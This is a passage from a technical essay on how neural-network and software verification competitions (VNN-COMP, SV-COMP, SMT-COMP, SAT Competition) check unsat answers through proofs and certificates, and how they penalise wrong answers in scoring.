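The checker only follows values that a clause forces, so it does no searching. Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues (2026) explain in *Documentation of VeriPB and CakePB for the SAT Competition 2026* that a typical solver's proof consists mostly of the clauses it learned from dead ends, in the order it learned them, and that these clauses all pass the checker's test. A solver can therefore write its proof as it works, although the file grows with every dead end.

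One of three programs (dpr-trim, gratgen or veripb) translates the solver's proof file into a more detailed proof, which a second, formally verified program checks. "Formally verified" means that its developers used a proof assistant, software that checks mathematical arguments step by step, to prove that the program accepts only correct proofs. The verified program cake_lpr checks the output of dpr-trim, CakePB checks the output of veripb, and GRAT has its own verified checker. These checkers can be fairly simple because the translator does the laborious part. If the translator has a bug, the solver may not get credit for an instance it solved correctly, but a wrong unsat answer still can't pass.

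VeriPB writes clauses as inequalities whose variables are 0 or 1. The first two clauses become a + b ≥ 1 and a + (1 − b) ≥ 1, which add up to 2a + 1 ≥ 2, so a must be 1. Anders and colleagues acknowledge that this has no advantage over the standard format for a conventional solver. It becomes useful with techniques such as symmetry breaking, which the 2026 winner uses.

### Loop invariants in SV-COMP

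Suppose a program sets x to 0 and then repeatedly adds 2 to it until an outside input stops the loop. The property to prove is that x never equals 7. Running the program can't prove this because the loop may run any number of times, but a *loop invariant*, a statement that holds before and after every pass, can. Here the invariant is "x is even". A validator needs to confirm that 0 is even, that adding 2 to an even number gives an even number, and that 7 is odd.

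SV-COMP's correctness witnesses contain such invariants. A verifier that rightly reports that a program is correct earns two points if at least one validator confirms its witness, and no points otherwise. Finding a bug earns one point.

Until 2025 validators had 15 minutes of CPU time to check a correctness witness, the same limit verifiers had for the original task. Some validators, such as CPAchecker and UAutomizer, are also verifiers, so they might have had time to solve the task from scratch whatever the witness contained. In 2026 the organisers cut the limit to five minutes. Beyer and Strejček hope this will lead verifiers to produce witnesses that are much easier to check than the original task is to solve.

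Many categories still lack usable witnesses:

| Property | Status of correctness witnesses in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A C program never calls an error function | required, except with arrays, floating-point numbers or heap memory (no support) and in concurrent programs (demo) |
| No integer overflow in C | required, except in concurrent programs (demo) |
| A C program always terminates | demo |
| Memory safety, memory cleanup and absence of data races in C | no support |
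| Java assertions | demo |
| No runtime exceptions in Java | no support |

In demo mode, validators examine the witnesses but their verdicts don't affect the score. In categories that don't require validation, an answer earns its two points by matching the expected result. VNN-COMP could not copy this exception, because it rarely knows the correct answers beforehand. The missing support for floating-point programs also suggests that validation would be hard to extend to neural networks, which consist almost entirely of floating-point arithmetic.

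### Voting on witnesses

SV-COMP also ranks the validators, so the organisers have to know which witnesses are correct. They know this for handcrafted witnesses and for those that accompany a wrong answer, and the validators vote on the rest. If at least two validators reach a decision and at least 75% of those agree, the majority's view becomes the expected result. Otherwise the organisers declare the task void. An outvoted validator loses 16 points if it rejected the witness and 32 if it accepted it. Developers can challenge an expected result, and if they convince the community, the organisers remove the task.

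In SV-COMP's published results (2026), the correctness-witness track had 105,754 valid tasks and 30,448 void ones, so 22% of the tasks produced no usable verdict. UAutomizer won with 89,983 of 155,987 possible points. Two other validators, Mopsa and LIV, finished with negative scores.

A vote among validators is less informative if the validators are related. In the demo category for concurrent programs, two tools from the University of Freiburg, UAutomizer and UGemCutter, scored 7,291 points and the maximum of 7,308. Goblint scored 764 and the other two validators scored zero, so most expected results in that category must rest on the agreement of the two Freiburg tools. This has limited effect, because a vote can change a validator's rank but not a verifier's score.

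### Unsat cores in SMT-COMP

Of SMT-COMP's five tracks, the Unsat-Core Track comes closest to requiring evidence for an unsat answer. A solver returns a core, which is a contradictory subset of the formula's assertions, and earns a point for each assertion it leaves out. Other solvers then have 20 minutes to check each core, which passes if more of them answer unsat than sat.

An unsat core makes the problem smaller, but the checking solvers still have to solve what remains. The track also uses only instances that the organisers already take to be unsat, so it tests how well a solver can reduce a contradiction to a small set of assertions and gives little evidence of whether its unsat answers are reliable.

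The main track doesn't require evidence, although some SMT solvers can write proofs. Alethe is a standard format for these proofs, and an independent program called Carcara can check proofs written in it. Winterer and colleagues don't explain in the rules why no track requires proofs. One likely reason is that the formulas vary, and each kind of reasoning needs its own proof rules.

### Unsat answers in VNN-COMP

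VNN-COMP requires no evidence for an unsat answer, which stands unless another tool refutes it with a valid counterexample. In the 2026 regular track, 1,982 (63%) of the 3,164 instances that α,β-CROWN solved were unsat. The unsat counts of all 13 tools add up to 13,202.

SobolBox shows how weak this check can be. Its method is unsound, yet it received credit for 204 unsat answers, and the organisers counted only two of its answers as incorrect. Some of the 204 may well be wrong, but nobody refuted them. NNV includes a method based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and an unsat answer from this method would earn the same ten points as a proof.

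Ladner and colleagues call a requirement for proofs "a longer term goal", and they point to growing research on how to generate them.

### What a proof for a network contains

A small network shows the ingredients. It has one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons, f = ReLU(x) and g = ReLU(−x). Its output is y = f + g. The owner wants y to stay below 1.5, so a counterexample needs y ≥ 1.5. Each neuron can reach 1, so separate bounds only show that y is at most 2. The verifier therefore splits the problem by the sign of x:

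| | x from 0 to 1 | x from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron, from the split | f = x | f = 0 |
| Second neuron, from a lemma | g = 0, since −x ≤ 0 | g = −x, since −x ≥ 0 |
| Equations to add | f + g − y = 0 and x − f = 0 | f + g − y = 0 and −x − g = 0 |
| Their sum | x + g − y = 0 | f − x − y = 0 |
| Largest possible left-hand side | 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 0 + 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |

In both cases the left-hand side must equal zero but can't exceed −0.5, so no counterexample exists. The proof is a tree with one split and two leaves. Each leaf contains a lemma about a neuron and a list of multipliers for the equations, both 1 here. A checker confirms that the two cases cover the whole range of x, that the lemmas follow from the definition of ReLU, and that the sums are right.

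The multipliers are a *Farkas certificate*. Multiplying each equation by its multiplier and adding the results gives an expression c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ, which must equal zero for any solution. The checker finds the largest value this expression can take by inserting the upper bound of every variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of every variable with a negative one. If that value is negative, the leaf has no solution. By a variant of Farkas' lemma, a classical result about linear inequalities, such multipliers exist exactly when a set of linear equations with bounds on the variables has no solution.

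The multipliers don't have to be exact. If rounding changes the first multiplier in the left column to 1.01, the sum becomes x + 0.01f + 1.01g − 1.01y, whose largest value is 1 + 0.01 + 0 − 1.515 = −0.505. This is still negative, so the certificate works. A verifier can search with fast, imprecise arithmetic as long as the checker calculates exactly.

*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification (2025)* attaches such certificates to assumptions about which neurons are active. If the assumptions lead to a contradiction, at least one of them is false, which gives a clause like those a SAT solver learns. In the toy network, the left leaf proves that the first neuron isn't active, and the right leaf proves that it isn't inactive. These two clauses contradict each other, as in the last step of the SAT proof.

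### Proof sizes and checking times

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced proofs of this kind for Marabou, a verifier that combines linear programming with case splits. The main difficulty is proof size. Some unsat instances have no short proof unless NP equals coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. But Marabou's proofs also contained a lot of unnecessary material, because the verifier recorded every lemma it learned, whether or not a leaf used it.

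Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, remove this waste by working backwards from each leaf. They keep only the lemmas that its certificate uses, the lemmas used to prove those, and so on. They also drop a lemma if the contradiction is strong enough without it. If the toy property had ruled out only y ≥ 2.5, the largest left-hand side in the left column would have been −1.5. Without the lemma g = 0, g could be as large as 1, which would raise this to −0.5. That is still negative, so the lemma would have been unnecessary.

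They tested the method on six sets of problems, each run on a single CPU. These included every VNN-COMP benchmark that proof-producing Marabou could reasonably handle, and there were only four (they used just part of CORA, an image benchmark):

| Benchmark | Certificates per proof, before | Certificates per proof, after | Checking time, before | Checking time, after | Solving time, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
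| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66 s | 7.8 s | 295 s |
| cersyve (control systems) | 163,592 | 51,284 | 14 s | 2.6 s | 93 s |
| CORA | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s | 1,583 s |
| safeNLP | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s | 15 s |

These are averages over the problems that all versions of the program solved, and the solving times include sat instances. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons, which Marabou describes with about 605 equations. If the program stored one 8-byte multiplier for every equation, an average proof would take about 1.5 GB before the reduction and 0.26 GB after it. Many multipliers are zero, so real files can be smaller. Still, without the reduction, 57 of 180 ACAS Xu queries exceeded the 16 GB memory limit. With only the first step, the removal of unused lemmas, none did, and the number of proved properties rose from 82 to 107.

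Checking took much less time than solving in these tests, but checking time grows quickly with network size. Before the reduction, a certificate took about 0.2 milliseconds to check on ACAS Xu and 33 milliseconds on CORA, roughly 150 times as long for a network with about 44 times as many parameters. Solving is also far slower than VNN-COMP allows. The 2026 CORA benchmark gives each instance 30 seconds on average, whereas Marabou needed 1,583 seconds, even though the researchers had already divided each instance into nine easier ones.

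### Detailed proofs and compact proofs

Some proofs contain every step, while others leave some of the work to the checker. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that produces the first kind. It combines Marabou with CaDiCaL, a SAT solver that tracks which neurons are active, and writes the whole proof in the Alethe format. Carcara then checks the proof with exact arithmetic.

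In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer argue that verifiers with more than 20,000 lines of code inevitably contain bugs, so their unsat answers need evidence. Their verifier, NeuralSAT, produces smaller proofs, but its checker has to call an optimisation program repeatedly and uses floating-point arithmetic.

Isac and colleagues compared the two tools on 180 ACAS Xu queries, with a limit of 90 minutes for solving each one:

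| | PICID | PICID on 16 cores | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsat answers | 95 | 110 | 135 |
| Proofs accepted | 94 | 98 | 58 |
| Proofs with gaps | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Checks that ran out of time or memory | 0 | 11 | 22 |
| No proof produced | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| Average solving time | 226 s | 128 s | 49 s |
| Average checking time | 114 s | 288 s | 731 s |

The times are averages over the queries that all the methods solved. NeuralSAT was the fastest solver, even without the GPU it can use. But PICID had more proofs that passed a check, and its check is stricter. If VNN-COMP had counted only unsat answers with accepted proofs, PICID would have won this comparison.

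The parallel version of PICID gave 598 unsat answers on four benchmarks, and Carcara accepted proofs for 527 of them, or 88%. In 54 cases PICID had solved the problem while simplifying it, a stage that its proofs don't cover. Another 12 checks ran out of time or memory, three proofs had gaps, and Carcara rejected two.

Proofs can help locate the source of a solver's error. On one cersyve instance, PICID answered unsat although Marabou reported a counterexample. PICID's proof had gaps at the cases where its arithmetic had become unreliable, and these gaps indicated the likely source of the error.

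### How far to trust the checker

A faulty proof checker can accept a wrong proof. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) proposes verifying only the proof checker, because verifying a whole neural network verifier is infeasible. Marabou's checker doesn't yet meet this standard, since it is a C++ program that uses floating-point numbers.

*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) began to rebuild the proof checker in Imandra, a proof assistant whose programs can calculate with exact numbers. This required different data structures and a more general form of Farkas' lemma. Isac and colleagues know of no other formally verified checker for these proofs, but they note that theirs lacks some basic optimisations, which limits it to small networks. Carcara can handle larger proofs but has not been formally verified. Other programs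 can translate the Alethe proofs it checks into Isabelle/HOL, a well-established proof assistant, so a doubtful proof could be checked again more strictly.

A more radical option is to prove the verifier correct. Rocq-NN-Roll does this in the proof assistant Rocq, but so far it only scales to networks with a few neurons. General-purpose SMT solvers that produce proofs don't scale much better. In Isac and colleagues' tests, cvc5 solved none of the ACAS Xu queries within two hours.

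### Why GPU verifiers are harder to check

The leading VNN-COMP tools would probably not split the toy problem. On the range from −1 to 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1, so y is at most 1 and the property holds. Linear bound propagation, the method behind α,β-CROWN, does this layer by layer through the whole network. It proves a lot in one pass, and a GPU can run it for thousands of cases at once.

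PICID doesn't use such bounds, and its developers say this is why it can't keep up with the best verifiers. They describe these methods as inherently complex to prove. In principle, a checker needs only one more rule, that a line on or above ReLU at both ends of a range is also on or above it everywhere in between. Rounding makes this rule awkward to apply. For a range from −1 to 2, the line is ⅔(x + 1), and the closest 64-bit number to ⅔ is slightly too small. At x = 2 the stored line is therefore about 10⁻¹⁶ below ReLU, and an exact checker would reject it. The verifier could round every slope up, but ordinary GPU code rounds to the nearest number.

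Rounding matters less for the lower bounds, because the line s·x never rises above ReLU(x) for any slope s between 0 and 1. A tool could therefore save the slopes it chose and let the checker calculate the rest. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes a similar method, in which verifiers export their multipliers as exact fractions and a small program checks them. *TorchLean* (2026) applies the idea to bound propagation inside the proof assistant Lean. Its checker repeats the calculation for each step of the network and accepts a bound only if it matches.

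The remaining obstacle is the storage and time that checking requires. Suppose a GPU tool needs a million cases to prove a property of the CORA network, which has 1,750 neurons. Saving one 4-byte slope per neuron for each case would take 7 GB. With 50,000 neurons, the slopes alone would take 200 GB. If each case took 33 milliseconds to check, as Marabou's certificates did, the checker would need about nine hours. The cases are independent, so 64 cores could ideally finish in nine minutes, which is tolerable for a few instances but not for thousands.

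Proofs would be easier to produce for a smaller network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) replaces the network with a simpler one whose possible outputs include all those of the original, and proves the property for that network. One part of the proof shows that the simpler network covers the original, and the other shows that the simpler network has the property. The method attempts a proof only after a verifier has returned unsat for the simpler network, so any fast tool can do the search.

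Even a proof in exact arithmetic covers only the idealised network, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that this is the wrong target for verification. The program that runs rounds its sums, so the order of the terms can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, but 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. A proof about the running program would therefore have to fix the order of every sum or allow for every possible order.

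### What the organisers could ask for now

If VNN-COMP had made proofs compulsory in 2026, it would have lost most of its entrants. PICID's developers cite only Marabou and NeuralSAT as earlier proof-producing verifiers for ordinary networks, and of the two only NeuralSAT took part. SV-COMP's demo mode seems a better example to follow. Teams could submit proofs for ACAS Xu, safeNLP and cersyve, where experiments show that checking is feasible, and the organisers could publish the results without changing the scores. The organisers would have to decide in advance which arithmetic a checker must use, since NeuralSAT's current checker rounds numbers and Carcara does not.

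For larger networks, tools could at least submit their list of cases, and the organisers could have an independent verifier check 300 of them, chosen at random. If a bug had spoiled 1% of the cases, this sample would miss all of them only about 5% of the time. It would probably miss an error in a single case out of a million, so it can't replace a proof, but it would take very little computation compared with running the tools. A separate check would have to confirm that the cases cover all the permitted inputs, because a tool that left out a case could otherwise pass.

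## Exposing and penalising wrong answers

When tools supply no proofs, organisers can catch a wrong unsat answer only if they know the right answer or somebody finds a counterexample. Every SV-COMP task comes with its expected result. In the category for checking whether a C program can reach an error, SV-COMP has 11,308 tasks without a bug and 3,067 with one. Many SMT-LIB instances also have a known status. VNN-COMP has known answers for very few of its benchmarks, and for the rest it relies on rival tools to find counterexamples.

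### When nobody finds a counterexample

ViT, a benchmark of two small transformer image classifiers, is the clearest example of the problem. Its proposers' filter left almost no sat instances, so a tool can answer unsat every time at almost no risk.

In 2023 Marabou answered unsat on all 200 instances of one benchmark. α,β-CROWN proved 79, and no other tool solved any. Marabou therefore received 100 points and α,β-CROWN 39.5. After the competition, the α,β-CROWN team discovered that Marabou was unsound on these networks. In the report on the 2023 edition by Brix and colleagues, Marabou's developers explain that the tool had passed the problem to Gurobi, which can report that no solution exists where they expect counterexamples.

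These 200 answers raised Marabou two places in the ranking. Marabou finished second, PyRAT third and NeuralSAT fourth, and their published benchmark scores add up to 594.0, 585.4 and 547.0 points. Without its points for ViT, Marabou would have had 494.0 and finished fourth.

The same thing may have happened again in 2026. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, answered unsat on all 200 ViT instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and Vibecheck 111. Nobody has shown that any of ACT's answers is wrong, and the proposers' filter makes it likely that many of the images are robust. But on CIFAR-100 ACT proved only 35 properties against α,β-CROWN's 127, so it would be surprising if it handled transformers better than every other tool. ACT's result cut α,β-CROWN's score on ViT to 61.5, although the tools would have finished in the same order without it.

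No tool found a counterexample in four of the 24 regular benchmarks of 2026: ViT, VGGNet16, YOLO (object detection) and nn4sys (networks inside database and streaming systems). Together they contain 484 instances, 14% of the track. In their review of the first three editions, Brix and colleagues had suggested that a certain share of every benchmark should be sat.

### Random formulas turned into networks

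The answers in the SAT ReLU benchmark are known by construction. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generates 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas at random, with 2 to 100 variables each, and turns each one into a network with one hidden layer.

A small example uses the four clauses from the SAT proof in the previous section: *a or b*, *a or not b*, *not a or b*, *not a or not b*. The network's inputs a and b may take any value from 0 to 1.

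- Each clause gets a neuron that equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For *a or b* this is ReLU(1 − a − b).
- The first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of these neurons. With inputs of 0 or 1, it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.
- The second output, y₂, adds up a − ReLU(2a − 1) and b − ReLU(2b − 1). Each term is 0 if the input is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

A counterexample must have y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0.

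| a | b | y₁ | y₂ | Counterexample? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | no |

The last row shows why the network needs y₂. At the point halfway between true and false, no clause is completely false, so without y₂ that point would pass as a solution. If the formula lacked its fourth clause, a = b = 1 would give y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0, so this assignment would be both a counterexample and a solution to the formula.

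All 13 tools have a result on this benchmark in 2026. According to Ladner and colleagues' tables, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright solved all 100 instances. The only errors were one by CORA, 14 by SuperSimple and 42 by Agate.

SuperSimple's result also looks odd because it received credit for 31 unsat answers, although it never splits the problem into pieces. In the toy network, the best straight line above ReLU(2a − 1) is a, so the bound for a − ReLU(2a − 1) is a − a = 0 at every point. Such bounds can't exclude the point a = b = 0.5, so a sound tool without splitting has to answer unknown. If Manino's networks behave the same way, SuperSimple's 31 unsat answers were correct only by luck, and its 14 errors may come from the same fault.

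ACT had no errors on SAT ReLU, but SAT ReLU covers only a small part of what a verifier does. Its networks contain only linear steps and ReLU, so it can't expose a mistake with softmax, which the ViT networks use.

### Counterexamples that attacks miss

SoundnessBench, by the α,β-CROWN team, also has known answers, but its networks look more like ordinary image classifiers. It follows earlier work by Zhou, Xu and colleagues on networks with hidden counterexamples. The proposers plant counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding, so they know an unsat answer on such an instance is wrong even if no tool can refute it.

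Counterexamples can be hard to find even in a network with one input. Suppose the input x lies between −1 and 1, the output is ReLU(1 − 1000·|x − 0.3|), and the property requires the output to stay below 0.5. The output has a narrow spike at x = 0.3 and is zero outside the range from 0.299 to 0.301. A standard attack starts at a random point and follows the slope uphill, but the slope is zero unless the attack starts on the spike, which covers a thousandth of the input range. With two inputs and an equally narrow spike in both directions, the chance of starting on the spike falls to one in a million. A verifier that computes correct bounds doesn't have this problem, since it can't discard the piece of the input range that contains the spike.

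The 2026 version has 60 instances on two networks. SuperSimple, which relies on a standard attack, found none of the counterexamples, while Vibecheck found 39 and α,β-CROWN found 45. Two tools made errors, NeuralSAT with eight and α,β-CROWN with one on its own team's benchmark.

Only seven of the 13 tools have a result on SoundnessBench. The other six include ACT, nnenum, SobolBox and Agate, which all had errors on other benchmarks. SoundnessBench uses only linear, convolutional and ReLU layers, which most verifiers support, so the organisers could reasonably make it compulsory.

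In 2026, scores were not yet based on the known answers. Ladner and colleagues list using known results as ground truth among the ideas they want to explore. Until the scoring uses them, a wrong unsat answer on SoundnessBench is not penalised if no competing tool finds the hidden counterexample.

### Comparing bounds with sample runs

Another kind of test doesn't need known answers. A verifier computes a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value, and these must hold for every permitted input, so anyone can check them by running the network on sample inputs. A single value outside its bounds proves that the bounds are wrong. ACT has this check built in, and its developers refer to *Detecting Unsoundness in Neural Network Verifiers via Concrete-Abstract Consistency*, by Liu and Sui (2026).

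In the two-pixel example from the beginning, with ε = 0.1, "cat" scores at least 1.2 and "dog" at most 1.3. If a bug makes the verifier compute 1.1 as the maximum for "dog", it answers unsat because 1.2 is greater than 1.1. The sample image (0.75, 0.45) exposes the wrong bound because it gives "dog" a score of 1.2. The property does hold, so the unsat answer is correct and no counterexample could have revealed the bug.

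The test is weaker when a bound is only slightly wrong. If the bug gave 1.29 instead of 1.3, only one in 800 images in the permitted square, all in one corner, would exceed the bound. A sample of 1,000 random images would miss them all about 29% of the time. With thousands of pixels, the corner becomes so small that random sampling is practically useless, and the test would need an attack that pushes each neuron towards its bound. ACT's ten errors in 2026 suggest that the check, at least as ACT uses it, misses some faults.

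### Rounding errors

A verifier whose method is correct can still give wrong answers because of rounding. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) casts doubt on whether proofs about exact arithmetic protect deployed networks at all.

Suppose a network adds 100,000,000 to its input x and then subtracts it again. In exact arithmetic the output is x. The owner wants the output to be at least 0.5 for every x from 1 to 2, and a verifier that reasons exactly will correctly answer unsat. But 32-bit floating-point numbers of this size are eight apart, so the computer rounds the sum back to 100,000,000, and the deployed network violates the property by outputting 0 for every permitted input. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such weights, but someone who supplies a network to others could insert them on purpose.

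Rounding can also cause errors in the verifier's own calculation. If the true lower bound on the cat's lead is −0.0000001 and rounding turns it into +0.0000001, the verifier wrongly reports a proof. In their 2023 review, Brix and colleagues judged that few or none of the submitted tools were sound for floating-point arithmetic. They thought the risk was greater for tools that use 32-bit numbers for speed, but considered large soundness bugs rare.

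They also suggested a benchmark specifically for rounding errors. None of the proposers describes a 2026 benchmark in this way. One obstacle is that the right answer depends on which arithmetic is used, as the example above shows. The organisers now fix the versions of the programs that check counterexamples, so they could treat the output of those programs as correct. A verifier that reasons exactly would then fail some instances even though its proofs were correct, so such a benchmark should probably not count towards the ranking at first.

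### The price of a wrong answer

Competitions penalise errors very differently. The SAT Competition disqualifies the solver. SMT-COMP ranks the solvers in a division by number of errors first, so a solver with one error finishes behind every solver with none, however few instances they solved. It also deducts points for that division in the competition-wide ranking. SV-COMP and VNN-COMP apply a fixed penalty for each wrong answer.

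These penalties can be compared by their break-even error rates. Suppose a right answer earns G points, a wrong one loses L, and *unknown* earns nothing. If a tool's answer is wrong with probability p, guessing raises its expected score when (1 − p)·G > p·L, that is, when p is below the break-even rate of G / (G + L).

| Competition | Right answer | Wrong answer | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
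| SV-COMP, program reported correct | +2 | −32 | 5.9% |
| SV-COMP, bug reported | +1 | −16 | 5.9% |
| VNN-COMP, 2021 and 2022 | +10 | −100 | 9.1% |
| VNN-COMP, since 2023 | +10 | −150 | 6.25% |
| SMT-COMP, ranking across divisions | one division | deduction for the division | about 33% per division |

The error rate that SMT-COMP tolerates applies to a whole division, so it is stricter than it looks. By the organisers' rationale, a solver should stay out of a division if its chance of making an error there is above about a third. A solver that gives 100 doubtful answers, each with a 0.4% chance of being wrong, already has a 33% chance of at least one error. The tolerated rate per answer is therefore far lower than in the other competitions, and it falls further as the number of doubtful answers grows.

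In VNN-COMP the effective penalty for wrong answers is lower than the one in the table, because a wrong unsat answer is penalised only if a rival tool refutes it. A tool can break even while being wrong 12.5% of the time if rivals refute half of its wrong answers, and 62.5% of the time if they refute a tenth.

The break-even rate also gives the number of sat instances a benchmark needs. A program that always answers unsat loses points if more than 6.25% of the instances have counterexamples that some tool finds. For ViT, 13 of the 200 instances would be enough. Their counterexamples should be hard to find, because otherwise the program could run a quick attack first and guess unsat only on the rest.

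SV-COMP deducts twice as many points for a wrong proof as for a false alarm, and awards twice as many for a correct proof as for a correctly reported violation. VNN-COMP deducts 150 points for either error. SV-COMP's approach seems better suited to safety, because a false alarm wastes some of the owner's time, while a wrong proof may lead the owner to deploy an unsafe network.

### The errors of 2026

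The organisers counted 1,135 incorrect results or missing counterexamples in the 2026 regular track. The last column of the table shows how many points each tool lost in the overall ranking by giving wrong answers instead of answering unknown.

| Tool | Errors | Where | Share of its answers | Ranking points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, 661 of them in safeNLP | 79% | 80 |
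| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP 86, SoundnessBench 8 | 3.4% | 140 |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP 54, malware detection 2, ACAS Xu 1, cersyve 1 | 4.0% | 128 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU | 0.9% | 65 |
| ACT | 10 | distribution shift 7, ACAS Xu 3 | 0.6% | 114 |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN (image generation) | 0.4% | 95 |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU | 0.06% | 15 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench | 0.03% | 17 |

NeuralSAT came fourth because its errors were concentrated in two benchmarks. It solved 2,637 instances, and its error rate over the whole track was below the break-even rate. On safeNLP, however, 8.2% of its answers were wrong, and it scored −3,270 points. The error rate for nnenum there was 6.0%, just under the break-even rate, and it scored 310 points. Without its errors, NeuralSAT would have come third, ahead of PyRAT.

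The ranking points lost per error vary widely. NeuralSAT lost 1.5 per error and SobolBox lost 47.5. Since every benchmark counts for at most 100 points in the ranking, one error lowers the score much more in cGAN, which has 21 instances, than in safeNLP, which has 1,080.

### Unsound reasoning or a faulty file

The organisers publish one number for wrong unsat answers and rejected counterexamples together, but these errors differ in seriousness. A tool that answers unsat on an unsafe network has a wrong proof, while a real counterexample can be rejected because the tool reasoned correctly but garbled the file.

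Agate's developer blames the errors on a bug in its counterexample processing, and the counts largely support this. On safeNLP, other tools found counterexamples for 662 instances, and Agate had 661 errors. Across the whole track, Agate received credit for 254 unsat answers but no sat answers.

The bug doesn't explain all of Agate's errors. In cGAN, other tools proved that eight of the 21 instances are unsat, so at most 13 can have a counterexample. Agate had 18 errors there, so at least five were sat answers on instances without a counterexample. The same calculation gives at least eight such errors in the power-grid benchmark and at least one in nn4sys. Agate's developer also mentions that its parser didn't support strict inequalities, which may have contributed.

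Less can be concluded from the counts for NeuralSAT. The other tools settled all of safeNLP, with 418 unsat and 662 sat instances. NeuralSAT correctly answered unsat on 390, so at most 28 of its 86 errors can be on unsat instances. At least 58 are therefore on instances with a real counterexample. On these, NeuralSAT either missed the counterexample and answered unsat, or found one that the checker rejected, perhaps because of the new exact check on inputs. The first would be a serious fault and the second a minor one.

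ACT's seven errors on the distribution-shift benchmark follow a more worrying pattern. ACT proved all 64 unsat instances and found a counterexample for one of the eight sat instances, and its errors are on the other seven. A tool that reports unsat too readily would produce this result, but so would a tool whose counterexamples for those seven instances were rejected.

Some errors fall between these two kinds because the tool misreads the specification and then solves a different problem. The organisers have not always treated these errors alike. In 2021 they removed the results of RPM, a Stanford tool, on one benchmark because of a parsing bug found after the competition, according to VNN-COMP's *vnncomp2021 results*. In 2023 they penalised NeuralSAT 35 times for parsing constraints wrongly. Brix and colleagues place these penalties in the nn4sys benchmark, but their detailed tables list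 all 35 under traffic-sign recognition.

Misreading a specification should count as a real error, since the owner of the network gets an answer to the wrong question. Such errors should become rarer because VNN-LIB 2.0 comes with ready-made parsers. Until 2026 each team had to write its own, and the tools accepted slightly different versions of the format.

Reporting separate counts of refuted unsat answers and rejected counterexamples would resolve most of these doubts. The organisers must already have the data, because they need it to compute the scores.

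### Scores that stop at zero

VNN-COMP counts a negative benchmark result as zero, so Agate had −97,530 points on safeNLP but a total score of 0. In the 2026 tables, every negative points value has a score of 0 beside it. The ranking also uses these zeros, as NeuralSAT's total shows. Its published 1,725.5 points equal the sum of its benchmark scores, apart from rounding, only if safeNLP and SoundnessBench both count as 0.

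The floor weakens the penalty when a tool makes many errors. NeuralSAT earned 9,630 points for correct answers on safeNLP, which 65 errors are enough to cancel, so its other 21 errors did not lower its score. The penalty deters a tool even less on a benchmark it can hardly solve. Suppose a tool proves two of the 18 VGGNet16 instances, which is worth 11 points. If it guesses unsat on the rest, it risks those 11 points for a chance of 100. Guessing therefore raises its expected score if there is more than an 11% chance that no tool finds a counterexample, and in 2026 no tool found one.

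A program that always answers unsat without reading the network would have scored surprisingly well in 2026. The estimate below takes the largest number of counterexamples any single tool found in each benchmark and deducts the 150-point penalty for each one.

| Benchmark | Instances | Counterexamples found | Program's points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 200 | 0 | 2,000 | 100 |
| nn4sys | 194 | 0 | 1,940 | 100 |
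| YOLO | 72 | 0 | 720 | 100 |
| VGGNet16 | 18 | 0 | 180 | 100 |
| LinearizeNN | 60 | 1 | 590 − 150 = 440 | 73 |
| MetaRoom (camera motion) | 100 | 6 | 940 − 900 = 40 | 4 |
| The other 18 | 2,729 | many | negative in each | 0 |

The program would have scored 477 points despite giving more than a thousand wrong answers. That is more than SobolBox's 450.8 and about 12 fewer than nnenum's 489.3. As far as the results show, no entrant did this, but a ranking in which this strategy would work gives developers too little reason to return unknown when in doubt.

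The floor also affected the 2023 ranking. NeuralSAT's 35 errors on the traffic sign benchmark gave it −5,250 points, while the best tool had 420. Without the floor, its normalised score on that benchmark would have been −1,250, and it would have dropped from fourth place to last.

SV-COMP allows negative scores. According to SV-COMP, one verifier scored −99,128 points in the 2024 category on reachable errors. Even at the full penalty of 32 points each, that takes at least 3,098 wrong answers. SV-COMP lists −50,037 as the lowest score among validators in the same category in 2026. Developers can avoid such scores by opting out of categories in which they don't trust their tool, and penalties should encourage them to do so.

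If VNN-COMP removed its floor entirely, one bug in one benchmark could outweigh everything else a tool did. Agate would have scored about −900 on safeNLP alone. A floor of −100 per benchmark would be a reasonable compromise. It would leave NeuralSAT in fourth place with 1,595 points and give the program that always answers unsat about −1,240. However, only refuted unsat answers should take a score below zero, so that a new team with a broken output file isn't treated like one whose proofs are wrong.

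## Scoring solved problems, speed and breadth

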